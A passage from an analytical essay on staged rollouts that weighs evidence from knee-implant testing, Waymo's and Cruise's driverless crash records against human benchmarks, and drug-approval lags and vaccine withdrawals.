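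The Optetrak also changed after the test. Plastic inserts made from 2004 on came in bags without a layer to keep out oxygen, so the patients in the RSA study had, in effect, received a different product. Oxygen can weaken the plastic and make it wear faster, and the debris destroys bone and loosens the implant. Slow wear would also fit the timing, since the tested group fell furthest behind after year seven.

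The Dutch data include at least about 2,600 of these operations, judging by the margin of error on the Optetrak's revision rate. Leaving them out would perhaps halve the ten-year gap, but the data would still not show any benefit from testing.

The lack of benefit may have more to do with the Netherlands, where surgeons had long reviewed the evidence on implants at annual meetings of their professional society and later used an expert panel's ratings. Dutch knee implants that hadn't been tested with RSA had usually passed some other check, and they do better than untested knee implants elsewhere. RSA could therefore add little in the Netherlands but still prevent many revisions in a country where almost any implant can be sold.

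The method of averaging may matter too. Hasan and colleagues averaged across designs, so a poor design with few users could count almost as much as a popular one, whereas Van der Lelij and colleagues averaged across patients. If surgeons soon abandon bad untested designs, those designs will worsen the average across designs much more than the average across patients.

Grouping different versions of a brand together does not explain the result. When van der Lelij and colleagues counted a knee as tested only if its exact version, coating or cement, and insert matched an RSA study, the ten-year gap grew to 4.0% against 3.3%. Stryker, an implant maker, funded the study but had no part in the analysis. The researchers warn against abandoning RSA because of this result.

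The larger weakness of all three studies as evidence on staged rollout is that they compare knee implants with and without a published RSA study. A test of staging would compare implants held back until the small study was finished with implants sold to everyone at once. The Dutch study counted a knee implant as tested only if the operation took place after the RSA results came out, so the same implant could be untested one year and tested the next. Some patients evidently received these implants before the results came out, and a small study can't protect many people if sales don't depend on it.

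### The first operations in each hospital

Some of the risk of a new implant comes from surgeons' unfamiliarity with it. Peltola, Malmivaara and Paavola (2013), in *Hip prosthesis introduction and early revision risk*, studied 39,125 hip replacements for ordinary arthritis, from all 76 Finnish hospital units that performed them. In a hospital's first 15 operations with a new stem or cup, the risk of a revision within three years was 1.3 times the risk once the hospital had done more than 100 operations with it (95% range 1.1 to 1.5). More than one in seven patients received a model that their hospital had used no more than 15 times.

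The same team had earlier found a 48% higher risk for the first 15 patients with a new knee model, and no extra risk after that (Healio, 2011). Their later study found that some models are harder to introduce than others (Healio, 2013). *Improved Pain and Function, Low Complication Rates, and 95% Patient Satisfaction*, a 2026 study of another knee model, found no learning curve in patients' results, but it was too small to assess revisions.

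Waiting doesn't remove this risk, because every hospital still has to do its first 15 operations, whenever it starts. If all 76 Finnish units adopted one new hip, 1,140 patients would be early cases. Assuming 3% of patients normally need a revision within three years, a 30% increase would mean about ten extra revisions.

A staged rollout can spare hospitals from learning to use implants that later turn out to be bad, but it matters how patients are spread across hospitals. If a trial divided 150 patients evenly among ten hospitals, all of them would be among the first 15 at their hospital to receive the implant. With two hospitals, only 30 would be. Spreading patients thinly would also make a good implant look worse than it is. Peltola's team wanted hospitals to manage the uptake of new models and to tell patients about a planned switch so that they could choose the established model instead,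 according to Medical Xpress' *Patients at risk of knee joint complications* (2011).

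## Have gradual rollouts made driverless cars safer?

Researchers can use joint registers to compare hundreds of implant designs, but only one driverless taxi company, Waymo, publishes enough data for outsiders to calculate its accident rate. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded its service in stages since 2020. Its data can show whether crashes became more frequent as the rollout sped up, but not what would have happened if Waymo had opened everywhere at once.

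### How Waymo expanded

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. For years a trained employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of this supervised driving and counts simulated collisions as well as real ones. The cars never ran off the road or hit a fixed object, and they hit the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulation, after that vehicle cut in and braked.

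Waymo opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). California also requires companies to deploy in stages. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes three: testing with a safety driver in the car, testing with only remote supervision, and commercial service.

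Waymo reported its first million rider-only miles, driven with no human driver inside the car, in February 2023. The total reached 7.1 million by October 2023, 56.7 million by January 2025, 170.7 million by December 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. Waymo added freeways, where speeds are higher, late in its rollout. By November 2026 it operated in 15 metropolitan areas, with freeway service in some of them. The crash data cover only five of these areas, none of which gets much snow, so they are little evidence of how safely the cars drive in it.

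The early stages produced little statistical evidence. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in the first million miles that a person would normally report to the police. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of around 4. When Waymo opened in San Francisco, its driverless crash record could not have shown whether the cars were safer than people, so the company had to rely on supervised driving, simulation and its own engineering reviews.

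### Two comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers made the main peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the crash reports that federal regulators require to calculate Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million rider-only miles. They compared it with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle.

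Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (Harvey, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, 2025). The largest difference was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles (95% range 87% to 99%). Waymo did not have significantly more crashes than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

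In July 2026, IIHS, the insurers' research institute, published an independent study of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. An airbag deployment was always enough to count a crash, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Its rate was 68% lower than the 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas and years (Smart Cities Dive). With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60% to 75%.

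The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had barely started there, so the result rests on a few crashes.

The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes there. Unlike Waymo's figure, the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damage property. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the discrepancy. If San Francisco police record few minor crashes, the human crash rate there will look lower than it is, while the researchers would still have counted Waymo's minor crashes.

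The IIHS study also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, although many people suspect that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

### How the human benchmark can mislead

All these percentages depend on the human benchmark, meaning the crash rate that researchers expect of human drivers in the same conditions. For injury crashes, Waymo calculates it roughly as follows:

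human benchmark = (vehicles in police-reported injury crashes ÷ miles driven) ÷ (1 − share of injury crashes that nobody reports)

The human crash rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a driverless fleet's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes. Most human crashes involve two vehicles, so human drivers nationally have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the first figure would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

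Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by 47%. The share may differ in the cities where Waymo operates. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate to June 2026 would be 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82% lower. Its comparison of crashes in which an airbag deployed also shows an 82% reduction, without a correction for unreported crashes.

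Location matters even more. Human drivers' benchmark rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The rate also varies within cities, so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

Driverless cars also often travel empty, so they have fewer people inside who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was inside the car in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 44% caused an injury when the driverless car was occupied, compared with 14% when it was empty. The figure for human-driven vehicles was 66%. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, Waymo's 82% reduction would fall to roughly 72%. Waymo replies that its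 airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes where airbags deploy is just as large.

The companies write the crash reports themselves, which may make them look better than they should. Jang used a language model to judge which crashes were worth reporting to the police, much as the IIHS researchers did by hand. The model rejected 46% of the crashes whose data fields named a police agency, because the written accounts didn't include a reason to call the police. If human readers made the same mistake, the IIHS study undercounted Waymo's crashes. But people fail to report about half of their crashes, so the benchmark is also an undercount, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

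Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash also distorts the comparison, this time by overstating the severity of driverless crashes. Operators often tow a driverless car because it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the driverless car was usually the one that got hit.

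The average human driver may also be too low a standard, since that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive. However, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims to compare driverless cars with newer cars driven by people. Over about 25 million driverless miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. Modern safety features therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

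Several of these problems could change the result by about ten percentage points, and they don't all favor Waymo. Together they make the exact size of the reduction uncertain, but they are unlikely to reverse it on city streets. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. Human drivers nationally have between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so they would be expected to have only three or four in 271 million miles.

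### Did crashes rise as the rollout sped up?

Waymo's successive datasets show how the comparison changed as the service grew:

| Data up to | Total rider-only miles | Miles added per month since the previous row | Injury crashes per mile, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | – | 80% fewer |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 3.3 million | 79% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 10.4 million | 82% fewer |
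| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 16.8 million | 82% fewer |

Monthly mileage grew about fivefold, and the advantage hardly changed. But each row includes all the earlier miles, which could hide a recent deterioration. Subtracting each dataset from the next isolates the newer miles.

In the four cities covered by both of the last two datasets, Waymo's published rates imply 122 injury crashes by December 2025 and 176 by June 2026. The 54 new crashes happened over 92 million miles, a rate of 0.59 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. That is an 18% fall, but with so few crashes the 95% range runs from a 40% fall to a 13% rise. The new miles were also driven in places or conditions where the benchmark crash rate for human drivers was lower, so Waymo's rate stayed 82% below the benchmark.

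Airbag crashes moved slightly the other way, rising from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage in them fell from 83% to 78%. This change could also be due to chance. It deserves some weight, though, because people can report an injury months later, whereas a company knows at once that an airbag has deployed. Waymo has revised injury figures before. Its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues first gave a rate of 0.41 per million miles for the 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) later raised it to 0.6, a difference of about one crash.

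Crashes with serious injuries or deaths are rarer still. The figures imply a total of three by December 2025 and the same total by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 20 more over the distance added between those dates. The total may grow, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

There is no clear sign that faster expansion made Waymo's driving more dangerous on city streets. The first results from Atlanta, a new city, are also encouraging, with seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, 87% fewer than the benchmark. But the data don't cover the other ten metropolitan areas where Waymo operated by November 2026, and any problems from a fast rollout would be most likely to appear there.

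Figures for the whole industry are less reliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that reported injury and property damage from automated vehicles in the United States grew 1.9-fold from 2024 to 2025, while miles grew 3.3-fold. That would mean the accident rate fell by about 40%. But in June 2025 federal regulators stopped requiring companies to report many trivial incidents, which would reduce the count even if driving had not improved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found no significant trend in incidents per mile in California between 2020 and 2024.

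### School buses and closed freeways

Some dangerous behavior doesn't show up in crash rates. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, though they hit nobody. Waymo finished installing corrected software on November 17, 2025 and filed a recall in December. A year later NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

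In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, both opened investigations.

Waymo had similar trouble with roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On November 5 three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market. This was the second time that year it had halted freeway driving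 in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

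A software recall normally covers every car that runs the software, so the number of recalled cars mostly reflects the size of the fleet. The recalls do show how well the staged rollout worked as a way of learning about faults. It revealed the faults before they had caused many injuries, and regulators and the company could pause one kind of driving without ending the rest. But Waymo's fixes did not always work. Its cars kept passing school buses after one correction and kept entering construction zones after another recall.

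The freeway trouble also shows that one stage of a rollout can reveal little about the next. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers exclude freeways, and hundreds of millions of miles on city streets were weak evidence of how the cars would respond to a lane closure at 65 miles an hour.

### Cruise, Uber, Tesla and Apollo Go

The closest comparison with Waymo is Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time and under the same system of permits. Chen and Shladover calculated crash rates for both companies there, along with rates for Uber's human drivers and for automated cars with a safety driver:

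| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver, 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without a driver, 2022–2023 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver, unpaid rides, 2022–2023 | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise without a driver, paid rides, 2022–2023 | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

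These rates are far higher than those in the IIHS study because they include minor bumps. Only two of Cruise's 44 crashes caused a reported injury. Chen and Shladover warn that the driverless samples are too small to prove that either company's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers, and Uber's drivers may not have reported every scrape.

The comparison between Cruise and Waymo is more reliable, since both had to report all their crashes to NHTSA. Cruise's crash rate was about four times Waymo's, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce with counts of 44 and 14 crashes. Both companies had passed through California's stages, so the stages did not ensure similar crash rates.

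Cruise, by contrast, had claimed that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. Its benchmark was about 65 human crashes per million miles, four times the rate that Chen and Shladover found for Uber. They suspect that the research behind that benchmark counted some crashes twice.

Regulators who expand a rollout based on its results depend on the company to report those results honestly. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand paid driverless service in San Francisco. That October, a human driver there struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise disputed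 this but later admitted, in a federal criminal case, to filing a false report that omitted the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Uber's test program never got past the stage with a safety driver. In March 2018 one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The system struggled to identify her, failed to predict that she would cross its path, and did not take the right evasive action, according to an IIHS account in EV Design & Manufacturing. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its operators poorly. A safety driver makes the first stage safe only if they are paying attention. One death is too few to calculate a meaningful accident rate, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* says there is no suitable mileage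 data for the period.

Tesla took a looser approach and released a driver-assistance system to ordinary car owners, who have to watch the road and take over when it errs. US companies reported more than 2,400 crashes of vehicles with such systems between July 2021 and November 2023, and most involved Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes Tesla's share mainly to the size of its fleet. Even comparing crashes per mile with Waymo's would be unfair. Owners make Tesla's system look safer when they prevent crashes it would have caused, but they may also make it look more dangerous if they grow bored or trust it too much. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate the driver and the system together.

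Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, would be a better comparison. But IIHS says Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so no comparable rate exists for Tesla's taxis or for those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Baidu's Apollo Go runs a large driverless taxi service in China, where NHTSA's reporting order does not apply, and no public data allow a comparison with Waymo or with local human drivers.

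### Pace or engineering?

Waymo's caution and the haste of Cruise and Uber could explain why Waymo succeeded and the other two failed, but other differences between the companies could explain it equally well. They used different sensors, software and testing methods, and they supervised their staff differently. Cruise's cars might have crashed more than Waymo's even if Cruise had expanded at half the speed. Expanding too fast may also be a symptom of a weak safety culture, along with supervising operators badly and misleading regulators.

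Waymo's crash record may affect how fast it expands, rather than the reverse. A company has good reason to expand faster when it sees few crashes, and may slow down or have to stop when it sees many. Researchers would then find low crash rates alongside rapid growth even if growth itself added some risk. Waymo also chooses which cities to enter and when, so the order of its launches is not a natural experiment.

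Waymo changed its software and hardware throughout the rollout, but its published comparisons pool all the versions, so researchers can't tell from them whether engineers learned something at a particular stage that prevented later crashes. Researchers would need crash and mileage data for each version to answer this. Preferably, Waymo would also choose at random which cars received an update first, as Uber's app developers do with new features.

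The large reduction at 7.1 million miles also complicates the case for going slowly. If the cars were already so much safer than human drivers in 2023, expanding gradually after that may have prevented few driverless-car crashes, while people continued to crash on the miles that Waymo did not drive. RAND's model is meant to estimate that harm. But the early result was based on about four injury crashes, and the comparison included no freeway miles.

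## Who is harmed while a new drug waits

Economists and doctors have tried since the 1960s to count the people harmed while a new drug waits. They usually start with the launch lag, the time between a drug's first sale anywhere and its first sale in a given country. A long launch lag is called drug lag.

### What Peltzman and Wardell measured

Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to reject a new drug as unsafe. Those rules were enough to keep thalidomide off the American market, although some doctors received it for experiments. The 1962 law required proof that a drug works, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over human trials.

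Peltzman first estimated how many drugs the law had kept off the market. Using data from 1948–62, he fitted a model in which the number of new drugs depended mainly on the size of the drug market. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16. Drug research might have been declining everywhere, so he also compared the United States with Britain. Companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

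He then valued the missing drugs by estimating, from prices and market shares, how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for new drugs than they actually paid. To estimate how much the law had saved on useless drugs, he checked whether doctors stopped using new drugs within four years. Before 1962, doctors had mostly kept using them, so he concluded that the waste was trivial and that the law cost consumers a net $330–400 million a year.

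This method assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, which the law's supporters doubted. Peltzman therefore compared his results with the American Medical Association's drug ratings. On a deliberately harsh reading of those ratings, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The law may have kept out some poor drugs, but Peltzman calculated that the money saved was much less than the loss.

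Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first.

A year later, in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, Wardell (1974) asked which country's patients had done better. The British had suffered more harm from new drugs because they had more of them. But new drugs caused only a tiny part of all drug injuries, and the older drugs that patients would otherwise have taken also had side effects. He judged that Britain had gained on balance, partly because it monitored drugs already on sale more closely. His conclusion was an informed opinion rather than a calculation, since he had little data on how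 much good the new drugs did.

Wardell and Lasagna (1975), in *Regulation and Drug Development*, describe harm from both slower and faster approval. American patients kept taking a dangerous type of coated potassium tablet for 12 years while a safer slow-release type was on sale in Britain. But British patients took ibufenac, a painkiller that Britain withdrew because it was toxic and that never reached the American market. Wardell and Lasagna accept that delay protects patients from dangers that other countries discover, but argue that this protection did not justify the harm caused by waiting.

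Propranolol, an early beta blocker, went on sale in the United States about three years later than in Britain. The FDA first approved it only for relatively minor uses and took another five years to add angina (chest pain from heart disease). A launch date can therefore overstate or understate how long patients went without a treatment.

The American lag lasted for decades. Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues (1989), in *The drug lag*, found that the United States was still 1.9 years behind Britain in 1983–87, the same as in the five years before. Most studies in the review *The drug lag issue* also found long delays in Sweden and Norway.

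The pattern reversed after the 1992 act that sped up FDA reviews, and other countries now learn from American patients more often than Americans learn from theirs. Olson (2009), in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches*, cites a count in which the number of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–92 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. More recently, nearly 85% of the new drugs on sale in the United States had arrived there first or in the same quarter as elsewhere, according to ASPE, a research office of the US health department.

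### Did patients abroad pay for American safety?

*Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) is the most direct test of whether waiting protected Americans. It covers drugs the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004 and counts reports of serious reactions during each drug's first two years on the American market. It accounts for the disease, the drug's novelty and the patients' age and sex.

Olson found that American patients had fewer serious reactions to drugs that had been sold abroad for longer before their American launch, probably because doctors abroad had already discovered some of the dangers. Olson was surprised to find that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad.

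These results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Among drugs already on sale abroad, those with more years of foreign sales had fewer reactions in America. Drugs launched first in the United States had no foreign track record, but they had fewer reactions than drugs that started abroad and arrived soon afterwards. The coefficients imply about 40% fewer reports for the American-first drugs, with a margin of error from under 10% to over 60%.

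Suppose each year of foreign sales cuts later American reports by 10%, an invented figure. A drug that reaches America just after its European launch has 100 reports. The same drug would have 81 if it arrived two years later, and 59 after five years. A drug launched first in America has about 60. The most worrying drugs would be those that launch abroad and reach America soon afterward.

Olson suggests that companies take their strongest applications to the FDA first. The gap was about the same for novel and less novel drugs when Olson examined them separately, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that companies are launching copies of existing drugs in America. Companies may also prefer to try out drugs they are unsure of in countries where injured patients are less likely to sue than in America. That would be an especially unfair form of displaced harm, because foreign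 patients would get the riskier drugs as well as getting them earlier.

Grabowski and Wang had earlier found no significant difference between drugs that went on sale abroad first and those that didn't. Their test left out the length of the lag, so the benefit of foreign experience and the weaker quality of foreign-first drugs could have cancelled each other out.

The first result is fairly convincing because it agrees with Grabowski and Wang's estimate for longer lags, but reporting habits could exaggerate it. The FDA particularly encourages doctors to report unexpected reactions. After five years of sales in Europe, fewer reactions are unexpected, so doctors may report less even if patients are harmed just as often. On the other hand, Olson could study only drugs that the FDA approved, so the data leave out drugs like ibufenac, which failed abroad and never reached the US. Avoiding such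 drugs was one of the main benefits of waiting.

#### Moving harm or preventing it

Even if waiting protected Americans, the total number of injuries may not have changed. Suppose that a new drug injures 1 in 1,000 patients until doctors learn who should not take it, and that 100,000 people a year would take it in America and another 100,000 abroad. What happens next depends on how doctors find the problem:

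| How doctors find the problem | Both launch at once | America waits until the problem is known |
|---|---|---|
| After two years, however many patients there are | 200 injured in America, 200 abroad | 0 injured in America, 200 abroad |
| After 200 injuries, however long that takes | 100 injured in America, 100 abroad | 0 injured in America, 200 abroad |

In the first case, America's delay works like a staged rollout for the whole world, and 200 fewer people are injured. In the second, the delay moves 100 injuries from Americans to foreigners without reducing the total, and doubles the time it takes to find the problem. In both cases, Americans go without the drug for two years. Olson's data cover only reactions in American patients, so they can't be used to distinguish between these cases.

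Like the seven-year rule for patients, waiting for other countries works only if someone else goes first.

### Japan's long wait

Japan had longer delays than the United States and may have benefited from them in the same way. *Analysis of pharmaceutical safety-related regulatory actions in Japan* (Yamada, Kusama and colleagues, 2010) studied 135 new drugs that Japan approved from 2000 to 2005. It counted the emergency safety notices and official safety instructions that the regulator issued in the first three years after approval. Drugs with longer launch lags had fewer of these notices and instructions, as did drugs that worked similarly to existing ones. The number of patients in the clinical trials made no significant difference.

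Yamada and colleagues say Japan may be "free-riding" on other countries' safety data, and warn that "a population that enjoys first-in-class drugs probably has to bear the risks". Their measure has a weakness, because a regulator has less reason to issue a new warning when the label already carries warnings from abroad. Those earlier warnings are still evidence that foreign information arrived in time to be useful, but they do not show how many Japanese patients were spared harm.

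Japan has since cut much of the delay. CenterWatch, a trade publication, reports that Japan's lag behind the United States for cancer drugs peaked in 2002 and had fallen to nine months by 2014, partly because companies had begun to include Japanese patients in global trials. ASPE also puts Japan's average lag behind American launches at about nine months. In 2025, as Japan was widening a program of conditional approvals, its health ministry's safety chief said the country needs to monitor new drugs more closely itself because it now has less foreign experience to rely on (Ebisawa, 2025, *Post-Marketing Oversight and Regulatory Reviews Must Work as One*).

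The bigger worry now is "drug loss", when a company never tries to sell a drug in Japan. Mochizuki and Maeda (2026) report in *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products* that in March 2023, nobody was developing 86 drugs for Japan that were approved in both the United States and the European Union. Most came from young companies or were for children or rare diseases. Japan's share of the world drug market fell from about 25% in 1998 to 4.4% in 2023, and companies worry about price cuts there.

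Slow regulatory review explains only part of today's lags. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* followed applications in five markets, including Japan, between 2014 and 2022. Median review times ranged from 9.2 to 14.1 months, while the median delay before a company applied ranged from zero in the United States to 18.5 months in Australia. Patients in a country where no company has applied may eventually benefit from experience with the drug elsewhere, but nobody chose that delay for the sake of safety.

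### Life-years gained and lost after the 1992 act

Philipson and colleagues estimate that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 act saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Neither figure comes from following patients to see who lived longer.

To estimate the gain, they used 662 drug approvals to predict how much later each drug would have arrived without the act. They then took 284 drugs with sales data and calculated how much the delay would have reduced the value of their sales. Drug companies gained about $11 billion from the faster reviews, after production costs and FDA fees. Patients gained between $7 billion and $19 billion, depending on how much of a drug's value the company could capture through its price. The last step turns money into years of life, at an assumed $100,000 per year:

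- low estimate: ($11 billion + $7 billion) ÷ $100,000 = 180,000 life-years
- high estimate: ($11 billion + $19 billion) ÷ $100,000 ≈ 300,000 life-years, or 310,000 before rounding

A large part of the "life-years" is therefore company profit. Without it, the gain falls to the patients' share, between 70,000 and 190,000 life-years. The result depends just as much on the dollar value given to a year of life. Philipson and colleagues also value a year at $300,000, which cuts the full gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years and the patients' share to between about 23,000 and 63,000. At that value, the patients' share could be smaller than the estimated loss.

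The estimate of life-years lost is closer to a count. Philipson and colleagues took nine drugs that companies submitted after the act and later withdrew for safety reasons, including Vioxx and Rezulin. The FDA had received reports of 3,252 deaths among patients taking them. The researchers used each patient's age and sex to estimate how much longer that person would normally have lived. The total was 55,601 years, of which Vioxx accounted for 21,815.

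They call this an extreme upper bound because they assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine drugs without the act, that the drugs helped nobody, and that the patients who died would otherwise have had a normal lifespan. Those assumptions overstate the harm from the act, but the bound includes only reported deaths. If the FDA heard about one death in five, the same method would give 278,000 lost life-years, close to the top of the range for the gain. The bound also leaves out about 16,000 reported hospitalizations that did not end in death, and any harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

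Olson objects to the estimate of patients' gains, which is probably too high. Philipson and colleagues infer a drug's value from spending on it, but insured patients pay only part of the price. If a patient pays $10 for a prescription that costs $100, the sale shows only that the drug was worth at least $10 to the patient.

Philipson and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not allow for patients switching from one drug to another. If a new blood pressure pill arrives a year early and replaces one that works almost as well, its sales may be large even though patients gain very little. A drug for a previously untreatable cancer could save far more lives with much smaller sales. The estimate makes it plausible that the act did more good than harm overall, but the ratio of several to one is much less certain than it looks.

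### The first rotavirus vaccine

The same delay can be reasonable in one country and very harmful in another, as a vaccine against rotavirus shows. Rotavirus gives young children severe diarrhea, and without treatment they can die of dehydration. In August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against it. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with one of about 4,600 infants who received a placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

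By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases after vaccination, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. At that rate, the original trials would have had about one extra case, too few to stand out from the cases that occur anyway.

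Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, which were developing the next two vaccines, then had to show that theirs did not carry the same risk. Merck tested RotaTeq in about 68,000 infants and GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix in about 63,000, with half of each trial on placebo. In the weeks after a dose, there were six cases of intussusception with RotaTeq and five with placebo in the Merck trial, and six with Rotarix and seven with placebo in the GlaxoSmithKline trial. Unlike with RotaShield, the cases did not cluster soon after the first dose. Monitoring after launch found a smaller risk that even these large trials had missed, somewhere between one and five extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants.

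The FDA approved RotaTeq in February 2006, after American infants had gone six and a half years without a rotavirus vaccine. Before vaccination, rotavirus killed between 20 and 60 American children a year and put more than 50,000 in hospital. CDC researchers estimated in 2003 that it killed about 440,000 young children a year worldwide, nearly all of them in poor countries. With about 130 million births a year, that is roughly 3,400 deaths per million children born.

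The table below estimates what RotaShield would have done per million infants vaccinated. It assumes that the vaccine prevents 80% of rotavirus deaths in the United States and 50% in poor countries, where the later vaccines also worked less well. It assumes that 1% of the extra obstructions are fatal in the United States and, as a worst case, that all are fatal in poor countries. For poor countries it uses the worldwide death rate, which is lower than their own.

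| Per million infants vaccinated | United States | Poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 5–15 | 3,400 |
| Rotavirus deaths prevented | 4–12 | 1,700 |
| Extra bowel obstructions | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | 1 | up to 100 |

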